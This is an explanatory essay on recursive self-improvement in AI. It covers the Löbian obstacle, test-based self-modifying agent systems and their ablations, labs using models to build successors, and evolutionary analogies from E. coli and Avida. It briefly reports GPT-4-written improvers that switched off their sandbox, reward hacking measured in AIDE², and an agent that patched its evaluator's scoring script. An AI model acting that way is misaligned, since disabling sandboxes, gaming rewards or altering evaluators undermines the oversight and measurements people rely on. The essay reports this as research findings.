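An agent that acts only on proofs has trouble approving a successor like itself, even with perfect axioms and unlimited time. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent approves successors with the same goals and standards, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

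The obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic and can express claims about its own proofs. Suppose the system can prove, of some statement, "if I can prove this, then it is true". Löb's theorem is that the system can then prove the statement itself. In symbols, with □P for "P has a proof in the system":

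if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P

A formal system that can prove that all its own proofs are sound is inconsistent, even though this ability looks harmless. Such a system could prove that if it has a proof of "1 = 2", then 1 = 2. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 1 = 2.

Suppose an agent controls the valve on a water tank, and its goal is that the tank never overflows. It opens the valve only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that doing so is safe. An engineer offers to replace it with a successor that follows the same rule, also using T, but thinks twice as fast. The agent has to prove that the replacement is safe, and it might reason like this:

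1. The successor will open the valve only if it has a proof in T that opening it is safe.
2. So whenever the successor opens the valve, T contains a proof that this is safe.
3. So whenever the successor opens the valve, it is safe.

The last step assumes that whatever T proves about the valve is true. The agent reasons in T, and by Löb's theorem T can't establish this in general without also proving that unsafe openings are safe. The agent therefore has to refuse a successor that any engineer would approve. It could avoid the problem by working out in advance everything the successor will do and checking each action separately, but this isn't possible when the successor is built to think of things the agent can't.

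An agent can get around the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is trustworthy. An agent at level 5 can approve one at level 4, which can approve one at level 3, and so on until the levels run out after five replacements. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed agents that can keep approving successors indefinitely, for instance by leaving the starting level as an unspecified number in the proofs. They regarded such constructions as technical workarounds that only partly addressed the underlying puzzle, and left open how an agent should judge successors when it reasons with probabilities.

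Trusting a successor too much also causes problems. In *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discuss an agent that has to press a button once, at any time. If it can always trust its successor, it may conclude each day that tomorrow's version will press the button, and so never press it. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues take a different approach in their work on logical induction (2016). Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and learns to trust its own later estimates, but it is much too slow to run on real problems.

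The Löbian obstacle affects a Gödel machine if the value of a rewrite depends on trusting proofs that the rewritten machine will find later. It doesn't affect a system that approves changes because they passed a test. Such a system gives up the guarantee that a proof provides, so its successor's trustworthiness in situations the tests didn't cover is an empirical question.

### Replacing proof with tests

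Schmidhuber had already tried a method without proofs in the 1990s. His success-story algorithm lets a system change its own learning procedure and keeps a record of each change. At intervals, it checks whether the system has earned reward faster since each surviving change than it did before, and undoes the changes that fail. Changes worth testing were hard to find at that time. Ren and colleagues explain that earlier systems had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, while a language model can propose modifications in ordinary language and code.

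A language model is a poor judge of its own proposals, though. Chen and colleagues cite research in which models without outside feedback mostly failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made it worse. They report that almost every new system relies on an external signal. Three systems built between 2023 and 2025 show how much can be achieved by testing a language model's proposals.

The first, the Self-Taught Optimizer, comes from Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023). It starts with a short program called the improver, which takes another program and a scoring function, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code. They scored each new improver by how well it improved other programs, and used the winner to improve its own code in the next round.

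In *Gödel Agent* (2024), Yin, Wang and colleagues let an agent edit its own code while it runs. The agent can inspect the code in its memory and rewrite both the part that solves tasks and the part that decides how to make such changes. The language model proposes edits based on earlier results. Despite its name, the agent tests these edits by their scores on sample tasks and does not prove that they are improvements.

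The Self-Improving Coding Agent (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) closely resembles the coding agent that rewrote its own editing tool. After each round of benchmark tests, the best version so far reads the archive of earlier results, chooses an improvement and changes its own code to make it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, also builds on lower-scoring versions. Each version of the Self-Improving Coding Agent received a score that combined task success, cost and speed. Over about 15 rounds, the agent gave itself better tools for editing files and for finding where a function is defined.

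| System | What it may edit | Reported gain | How it stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver program | On one logic task the improver hadn't practised on, from 21% to 75% | Got worse over the rounds with a weaker model, GPT-3.5 |
| Gödel Agent | All its running code, including the code that makes edits | 64% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 53% for agents from an earlier automated design method | About one run in seven ended with a worse agent than it began with |
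| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Its tools, prompts and control logic | From 17% to 53% on a sample of real software repairs | Almost no gain on reasoning problems that the model already handled well |

All three left the foundation model unchanged. This probably explains much of the stalling, because the same model proposes every change and a better scaffold helps it only so far. The coding agent gained most where its tools had been holding the model back. On reasoning problems, the extra scaffolding could even interrupt a model that did better alone. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues let Gödel Agent choose which language model to use. Its score on the mathematics problems rose to about 91%, partly because it had switched from GPT-3.5 to the stronger GPT-4o. The switch was a real improvement, but the added capability came from a model that OpenAI had built.

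The Self-Taught Optimizer also shows that the two routes can overlap, since directed self-modification can add more search. Many of the changes GPT-4 suggested to the improver's code were search methods, including genetic algorithms, a form of evolutionary search that relies on variation and selection. In a small fraction of cases, GPT-4 wrote improvers that switched off the sandbox, the barrier that keeps untrusted code away from the rest of the computer.

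### Laboratories that build with their own models

An AI laboratory can change the part that these three systems did not. Its models write code and run experiments to help train their successors, which can then do more of the work. The loop is looser than in a Gödel machine because people take part throughout and each cycle takes months. *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that some companies count any contribution by AI to improving models as recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that improves models without people.

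By the looser standard, self-improvement has already happened. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes OpenAI's February 2026 announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company says helped to engineer itself. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. He thinks attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

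Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company gives each new model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and is asked to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

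Gains on a well-defined task don't translate directly into research progress. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says that figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

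Claude agents have also run a whole research project, on how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The project measured how much of the gap between the weaker model's performance and the stronger model's potential this supervision closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses, shared results with one another, and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for roughly $18,000 in computing. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

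Humans are still better than models at choosing what to do next, though their advantage may be shrinking. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher was about to take an unproductive turn and asked various models what they would do instead. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the models' answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher chose badly, these figures can show that models are improving but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

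In September, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, up from below 1% in February (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Leading meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. To make the estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how staff and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude rate how automated each one was. The rise is too large to be noise, but its exact size depends on Claude's ratings and on the line between helping and leading, which Anthropic concedes is partly subjective (吕, *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, 2026).

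OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

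Later figures show that the intern's abilities are uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

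### Is there a self in the loop?

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. In a Gödel machine, it is clearly the program, which contains a description of itself and rewrites itself. In a laboratory, one model writes code, a training run uses that code and a great deal of data to produce a different model, and people choose the goals and pay for the computers. The first model remains unchanged. It can read the training code, but it has no comparable description of its own weights and couldn't identify which ones to change to become better at research.

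Salvaggio also argues that models can't yet evaluate every part of the process equally well. He cites an experiment in which researchers gave agents the questions behind papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet published, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could handle the engineering, but they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed and didn't make good use of feedback. In Anthropic's supervision project, by contrast, the agents received a score after every experiment that showed whether they were getting closer. The two results are compatible if the agents' weakness lies mainly in deciding what would count as success.

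That seriously limits how much of the work a laboratory can hand over. The objection that no single system is improving itself is weaker, because Good's argument requires only that one machine can design a better one, and a succession of different models would do. But without a system that understands its own design well enough to predict the effect of a change, a laboratory still has to train and test models to find out which changes help, and pay for the failed attempts too.

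## What happens when the two methods are combined?

An agent that rewrites itself and builds only on its best version can get stuck at a local optimum. Open-ended search usually addresses this problem by keeping an archive of many versions. Since 2025, several groups have built systems that combine self-modification with an archive. Each agent edits its own code in response to its failures, while a surrounding search stores the versions and decides which ones to build on. Most of these groups also ran ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time and give the most direct evidence of what each part contributes.

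### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known of these systems comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with coding tests. The archive begins with one deliberately simple agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and an editing tool that can only show or overwrite whole files. Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
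2. A separate language model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then writes a request for one general improvement, much as a user might write to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent, its child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on the more demanding benchmark the most promising children go on to a total of 200.
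5. Every child that can still edit code enters the archive, whatever its score.

The program chooses parents at random, with a preference for agents that score well and have few working children. For an agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and has *n* working children, the weight is:

weight = [1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))] × [1 ÷ (1 + n)]

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children gets a selection weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30% and has no children gets about 0.12, so the program is slightly more likely to build on the weaker agent. Even the worst agent in the archive has some chance of being selected.

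Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real repairs to open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best evolved agent solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot set, the figures were 14.2% and 30.7%. The best evolved agent on SWE-bench nearly matched the best independently checked, human-designed open-source agent as of spring 2025, which solved 51.0% of the same tasks. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

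The foundation models stayed frozen, so the whole gain came from the scaffold. The winning SWE-bench agent could view part of a file and replace a single passage in it. It also made several attempts at a task and had a language model pick the best one. Two of its ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their own parents, and a search that accepted only improvements would have discarded them.

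The ablations varied either which agent the system edited or which agent did the editing. The Polyglot figures in this table come from the 50 tasks that guided the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Full archive, but the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
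| Always builds on the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, self-modification achieved almost nothing. Much of the archive's value came from undoing mistakes. Going back to the best version each time added about 17 points on SWE-bench, because a bad edit no longer damaged all later versions. Allowing weaker versions to produce new versions too, which is the part that depends on stepping stones, added about 10 more. Letting improved agents make the edits added 11 points.

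These estimates are rough. Zhang and colleagues report no repeats of the ablations, although three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points. The full system's run on SWE-bench also cost more than twice as much as the runs with no archive or a fixed editor, which cost about $10,000 each. The better agents tended to use the language model more heavily, so some of their advantage may come from spending more on each task.

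The improvements carried over to other models unevenly. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of the tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0%. But the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Some of its changes probably made up for weaknesses of o3-mini, the model that did the Polyglot tasks during the search.

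### An improver that can edit itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent can improve the code it uses to make edits, but the step that decides what to edit follows a fixed prompt written for coding agents. The design also assumes that an agent that gets better at the tests gets better at modifying itself. This is plausible when the tests involve coding, but an agent that learned to write better poetry wouldn't necessarily get better at rewriting its own code.

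*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. A hyperagent is a single program made up of a task agent, which does the tasks, and a meta agent, which can edit both the task agent and itself. At the start, the task agent makes just one call to a language model, and the meta agent has only two tools, access to earlier test results, and an instruction to modify any part of the code. The archive works much as before.

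The researchers ran this system for 100 rounds on two kinds of task at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In reward design, it writes the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The agent wrote rewards for walking forward during the search, but in the final test it had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on held-out tests over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

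| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Meta agent can't change | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The zeros for paper review make the ablations look more decisive than they are. The starting agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, so its score doesn't measure how well it could judge papers. With only two possible answers, random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5 on an even mix of papers. Much of the rise to 0.710 may therefore come from discovering the format, although the final score also beat the 0.630 of a human-designed reviewing agent. The interval for the version without an archive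 extends to 0.560, so at least one of its five runs must have produced answers in the right format, which the median doesn't show.

Reward design gives cleaner evidence because the starting agent occasionally produced a reward that worked. The system with a fixed meta agent improved somewhat, and the full system improved more. The full system almost always wrote rewards that taught the robot to jump, while the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often wrote rewards that made it stand tall, a local optimum. However, the full system's lead over the hand-adapted one wasn't statistically significant on either task. An editable meta agent seems able to replace the human work of adapting the improver to a new field, but it hasn't clearly done it better.

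Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the meta agents had learned anything general by moving hyperagents from these runs to the new task of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent, let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds, and measured how much the best one improved on the starting score. The median gain was 0.630, compared with 0.620 when they moved only the meta agent and 0.100 when they moved only the task agent. There was no gain with an untrained hyperagent or with agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine.

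The transferred meta agents had built their own ways to track scores across generations and leave notes for later rounds. According to one set of notes, an early version rejected too many papers, a later one was better balanced but less accurate, and a subsequent edit overcorrected, so that the agent accepted 94% of papers. Such notes let a meta agent base its next change on what had gone wrong before. However, the starting score in mathematics grading was again zero because of formatting, so part of what transferred may be an ability to deal with that particular obstacle.

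There is little evidence yet that these gains compound. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 in mathematics grading and new ones reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't significant. Previous experience seems to have saved time without raising the final score much. Zhang and colleagues write that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. They also kept parent selection and evaluation fixed in the main experiments, so people still defined what counted as better.

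### Better parents and better evidence

Both systems favour parents with high scores. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. The score-based measures that earlier systems used correlated at only 0.27 to 0.44 with the long-term success of an agent's lineage.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. It pools all the tests the clade's members have taken and calculates the share they passed. Suppose agent A passed 10 of 20 tests and its children passed 12 of 60, while agent B passed 6 of 20 and its children passed 30 of 60. A's own score is higher, at 50% compared with 30%, but the system would tend to build on B because B's clade passed 36 of 80 tests and A's passed 22 of 80. This measure correlated with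 long-term success at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also saves computing time by deciding, one task at a time, whether to test an existing agent further or create a new one. The Darwin Gödel Machine puts every new agent through a whole batch of tests, even if it fails the early ones. On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7%, while the best agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent solved 50.0% and 53.3%, not necessarily in that order. That is a lead of only two to four tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used 2.38 times less processor time, which may be the more useful result.

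Wang and colleagues also connect their measure to the original Gödel machine by proving that a system given perfect information about how each agent's line would turn out could reproduce that machine's decisions. The result assumes, among other simplifications, that finding proofs uses no resources and that only the final agent's performance matters. In practice, the system has to estimate how a line will turn out from its past results, and it chooses parents on that basis without an explanation of why one agent has better descendants than another.

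In the earlier systems, an agent typically edits itself after seeing the record of one failed task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improves the evidence behind each edit by also letting the agent make comparisons. The agent can compare its own attempts at two tasks, which helps it tell a lasting weakness from an accident. It can also compare its failure with an attempt at the same task by an agent from a different branch of the archive. It then works out what the other agent did differently and adapts that behaviour to its own design, rather than copying the code.

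Liu and colleagues compared their Mendel Gödel Machine with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, giving both the same language model, starting agent and budget of 200 test attempts and 24 edits. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the starting agent solved 50.8%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine raised this to 77.9% and the Mendel Gödel Machine to 93.2%. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine raised it to 78.3%.

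The Mendel Gödel Machine's score on Polyglot fell to 79.7% without comparisons between tasks and to 74.6% without comparisons between branches. The latter is below the 77.9% scored by the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which makes neither kind of comparison. Differences of a few points are therefore probably noise, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few independent runs. The 15-point lead on Polyglot is harder to explain as noise. Without further editing, the agent also solved 26.7% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent.

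The Mendel Gödel Machine can compare branches only if it has kept several. Its archive therefore both preserves stepping stones and supplies the evidence for directed changes, which makes it hard to separate the two methods' contributions to the gain.

### Improving a research agent

Coding benchmarks are a stand-in for skill at AI research, the ability that matters most in recursive self-improvement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) measured that skill more directly with AIDE², a system from Weco AI. Its inner agent receives code with a measurable result, such as a program that trains a model, and tries to improve it. Its outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code and keeps a rewrite only if the new version's solutions score better on data the inner agent never sees. Every version has the same dollar budget for each task, so a version can't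 win simply by spending more, as it could in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven. The inner agent's average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system kept two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the final agent on four benchmarks not used in the search.

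| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming-contest optimisation) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The rewrites changed how the inner agent searches. The starting agent always refined its best solution, while the final agent divides its effort among five styles of solution, from conservative to aggressive. After every five steps, the final agent takes the best solution so far and develops it in a different style. As with the Self-Taught Optimizer, editing an agent's code led to more search. The outer agent always edits the best version so far, yet it produced an inner agent that explores more widely. The final agent also sends its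 language model short summaries instead of the full history. On two of the benchmarks, this made prompts about 50 times shorter, which can leave room in a fixed budget for more attempts.

Reward hacking became less common, even though selection for higher grades could have encouraged it. Srikanth and colleagues measured it on 38 cases in which an agent had to speed up a low-level graphics-chip program. They counted a case as reward hacking if the program ran faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half of that speedup in real model training. The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 32% for the final one and 39% for the engineers' agent. The researchers can't tell which rewrites were responsible. The final agent also includes a patch for a scoring script that used to crash whenever a single test case failed, which was a useful repair but changed part of the evaluator.

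Srikanth and colleagues call this process recursive self-improvement, but the engineers' agent filled the outer role throughout the main run, so the improved agents didn't make the next improvements. To test whether an improved agent would do that job better, the researchers put the version from step 47 in the outer role for three runs of 50 steps and compared these with three runs led by the engineers' agent. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent seemed to reach that level sooner, after about 20 steps compared with about 40, but the researchers consider three runs of each too few to settle the question.

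### Jumps and ceilings

Two results in these experiments look like capability jumps. The hyperagents' score in paper review rose from zero to 0.710, and AIDE²'s score in weather forecasting tripled. The hyperagents' initial zero came from a formatting failure, and AI Impacts' method rightly excludes changes from zero. In weather forecasting, the starting agent found a comparably good solution in at most one of its three attempts, while the final agent found one every time. The average rose so much because an occasional success became a reliable one, a threshold effect like that of the first nonstop transatlantic flight. This result also comes from a single task.

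The other gains mostly came in smaller steps. AIDE²'s seven accepted rewrites added an average of about 0.011 each. They came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so they weren't becoming more frequent. The six later runs also ended at an average of about 0.78, whichever agent was in charge, which was close to the main run's final level. This suggests a ceiling that depends more on the inner agent's language model, its budget or the tasks than on the improver's skill. The Darwin Gödel Machine's progress flattened early when the starting agent made every edit. The full system kept improving for longer, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether more than 80 rounds would have brought further gains.

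The ablations support using both an archive and self-modification. Without an archive, self-modifying agents have trouble recovering from bad edits. Without self-modification, the archive still grows, but the agent producing the new entries never improves. On the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding tests, building on weaker agents and letting improved agents do the editing helped about equally. But the choice of foundation model could matter more than either. In the Mendel Gödel Machine's experiments, a newer model solved 68.3% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks before any self-modification. The Darwin Gödel Machine had finished at 50.0% on a larger set that included those tasks, after 80 rounds with an older model that it could not change.

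## Has blind evolution made sudden jumps?

The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds, and the longest hyperagent runs lasted 200. A blind search can go far longer than that without finding anything important, so evolution provides the best records of long waits followed by sudden gains. Researchers can restart the evolution of bacteria and digital organisms from saved copies to find out what a gain depended on. Nobody can rerun the evolution of human intelligence, though people often cite it as a precedent for AI.

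### The cloudy flask

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, laboratory staff move 1% of each population into fresh medium, where the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the glucose they feed on runs out. They also freeze a living sample of each population every 500 generations.

The medium contains about twelve times as much citrate as glucose, but *E. coli* has no working way to bring citrate into the cell when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces the citrate to a 1950 recipe, whose inventors added it to make penicillin more lethal. Later laboratories kept the recipe, so Lenski's flasks held a large supply of unused food more or less by accident.

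*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli* (Blount, 2011) reports that on 25 January 2003, a member of the laboratory found one flask much cloudier than the others. Contamination had caused every earlier case, so the laboratory discarded the population and restarted it in March from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the flask was cloudy again. None of the colonies tested from the 8 April sample could grow on citrate, but 70% to 97% of those from the following days' samples could. The flask became about ten times as cloudy as the others.

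The frozen samples contain cells from around generation 31,500 that could use a little citrate, more than seven months of daily transfers before the population expanded and turned the culture cloudy. *E. coli* has a gene for a citrate transporter, but the gene is normally inactive when oxygen is present. In one cell, a copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA and placed a second copy of the gene next to a switch that works in oxygen. This transporter exports a useful molecule, succinate, for each citrate it brings in, so the first mutants gained little. Their descendants took over after a further mutation activated another transporter, which recovers the succinate.

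Researchers therefore could not have anticipated the takeover by measuring cloudiness. Testing cells directly for growth on citrate could have warned them months ahead, but they would have had to screen a great many cells because the early citrate users were extremely rare.

The new ability also remained imperfect. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli in a novel citrate-only resource environment* (Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues, 2020) reports that citrate users adapted quickly when moved into a medium without glucose, but many cells still died.

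### Replaying the search

The ability may have required one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations, harmless or useful for other reasons, may have made it easier to evolve. To distinguish these explanations, Blount restarted evolution from frozen cells of different ages. If the first explanation were right, old and recent cells should be equally likely to evolve the ability.

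Blount found no cells that could use citrate among 8.4 trillion of the ancestral strain, or among 9 trillion grown from 60 samples from the first 15,000 generations. Later strains produced such cells significantly more often, though still rarely. Leon and colleagues note that all the strains that produced them came from generation 20,000 or later.

Leon and colleagues then tested the first step directly. They inserted an active copy of the transporter gene into the ancestor and 23 later strains, and had each modified strain compete with an otherwise identical one. The inserted gene gave the ancestor a barely detectable advantage of about 1.0%, compared with the 2.2% that the duplication had given the strain where the ability originally evolved. But the inserted gene was harmful in 11 of the 23 later strains, and in five of those it cut competitive fitness by more than 20%.

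These results suggest that earlier evolution prepared the population for citrate use by removing obstacles to it. At the start, the first step toward using citrate was probably slightly useful, but rivals with better ways to use glucose would have driven any early citrate users extinct. Some of the mutations that improved glucose use then made the first step harmful. Citrate use became likely only after further mutations had removed the harm and improvements on glucose had become rarer. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* links the change to an earlier adaptation, in which some cells fed on acetate that others released. Selection for immediate gains had kept the population from using this stepping stone for thousands of generations, which is the problem that novelty search and archives are meant to solve.

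Other microbiologists attribute the long wait to the conditions of the experiment. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, grew *E. coli* on citrate alone, or on citrate with a little glucose or glycerol that ran out early in a week-long cycle. They isolated 46 independent citrate-using mutants, and the first mutations took as few as 12 generations. Most came from another strain, K-12, but Lenski's ancestral strain also evolved citrate use within 63 days, or roughly 60 generations, even at the glucose and citrate concentrations used in his flasks. The main difference was that his bacteria received fresh glucose every day, while these spent most of each week with only citrate.

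Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, add that Lenski's strain has a defective gene that prevents it from activating the succinate transporter in the usual way. They put the chance of getting both necessary mutations at about 1 in 10¹⁴, and think these odds explain the wait without any preparation. If they are right about the odds, Blount should have expected to find no citrate-using mutants among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, so finding none can't settle whether preparation was needed. The greater success of later strains is harder to explain without preparation. Lenski and others think the fast experiments are irrelevant to what happened in his flasks, where none of the other eleven populations has evolved the ability in the two decades since.

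Both sides accept that the same kinds of mutation produced the ability in the slow and fast experiments, so they disagree partly about what "rare" means. The step was rare when citrate brought a 1% or 2% advantage among many competing improvements, and common when a cell needed citrate to keep growing. By analogy, a long plateau in an AI search doesn't show that the next ability is intrinsically hard to reach, because the search might find it quickly with a different evaluator.

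### Rewarding the intermediate steps

Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used a computer to test how much intermediate steps matter in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003). Their system, Avida, contains short programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for processor time. A program received extra time if it could compute any of nine logic functions on pairs of numbers. The hardest was "equals", which compares two numbers bit by bit and marks the positions where they match. The shortest program the researchers could write for it used 19 instructions.

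Each population held up to 3,600 programs and started with an ancestor that could copy itself but computed none of the functions. When all nine functions earned rewards, 23 of 50 populations evolved "equals". When only "equals" earned a reward, none of 50 did, even though these populations produced more distinct programs on average. Without rewards for simpler functions, selection did not favor programs with the pieces from which "equals" evolved in the successful populations.

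In the lineage the researchers examined most closely, the mutation immediately before the one that produced "equals" cut the program's fitness by more than half. When they reversed the earlier mutation in the successful offspring, "equals" stopped working. A search that accepted only improvements would have rejected the parent that carried the harmful mutation.

The final mutation brought a large gain because "equals" multiplied a program's processing speed by 32. But the researchers had chosen that number, and they had doubled the reward with each level of difficulty. So the experiment is better evidence about what a blind search needs than about how large its jumps naturally are.

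### Why the wait is long and the change is fast

Population genetics can explain this pattern with a simple case, in which two mutations are useful together but the first does nothing alone. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, derived the expected wait for organisms that reproduce without sex:

expected wait in generations ≈ 1 ÷ [N × μ₀ × √(μ₁ × s)]

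Here *N* is the number of organisms and *s* is the advantage of having both mutations. An organism acquires the first mutation with probability μ₀ per generation, and one that already has it acquires the second with probability μ₁.

Suppose there are 10,000 organisms, both probabilities are one in a million, and the advantage is 5%. The wait then follows in four steps:

1. The first mutation appears in N × μ₀ = 0.01 organisms per generation, or about once every 100 generations.
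2. Most of these lineages soon die out by chance. The probability that one lasts *T* generations is about 1 ÷ T, and a lineage that does so grows to about *T* members. It therefore provides about T² opportunities for the second mutation.
3. At each opportunity, the second mutation has to occur and its carrier's descendants have to survive their first few generations, which they do with a probability of about *s*. The combined chance is μ₁ × s, or 1 in 20 million.
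4. A lineage is likely to succeed once T² reaches 20 million, which means lasting about 4,470 generations. About one lineage in 4,470 does so. With a new lineage every 100 generations, the expected wait is about 447,000 generations.

Once established, the double mutants increase from 1% to 99% of the population in about 184 generations. The wait is more than 2,000 times as long as this visible change.

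The formula applies when *N* × μ₀ is well below 1, as it is here, and when *N* is well above 1 ÷ √(μ₁ × s), which is 4,470. The example's population is only about twice that, so its result is rough. In much smaller populations, the first mutation usually spreads to every organism by chance before the second appears, and the wait is about 1 ÷ μ₀, or a million generations. Different standard assumptions about how much the number of offspring varies can also halve the estimate.

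The table shows how the expected wait changes when one assumption changes. The third row uses Weissman and colleagues' corresponding formula for a harmful first mutation.

| Change to the example | Expected wait, in generations |
|---|---|
| None | 447,000 |
| Final advantage of 20% | 224,000 |
| First mutation lowers fitness by 1% | 20 million |
| Ten times as many organisms | 45,000 |
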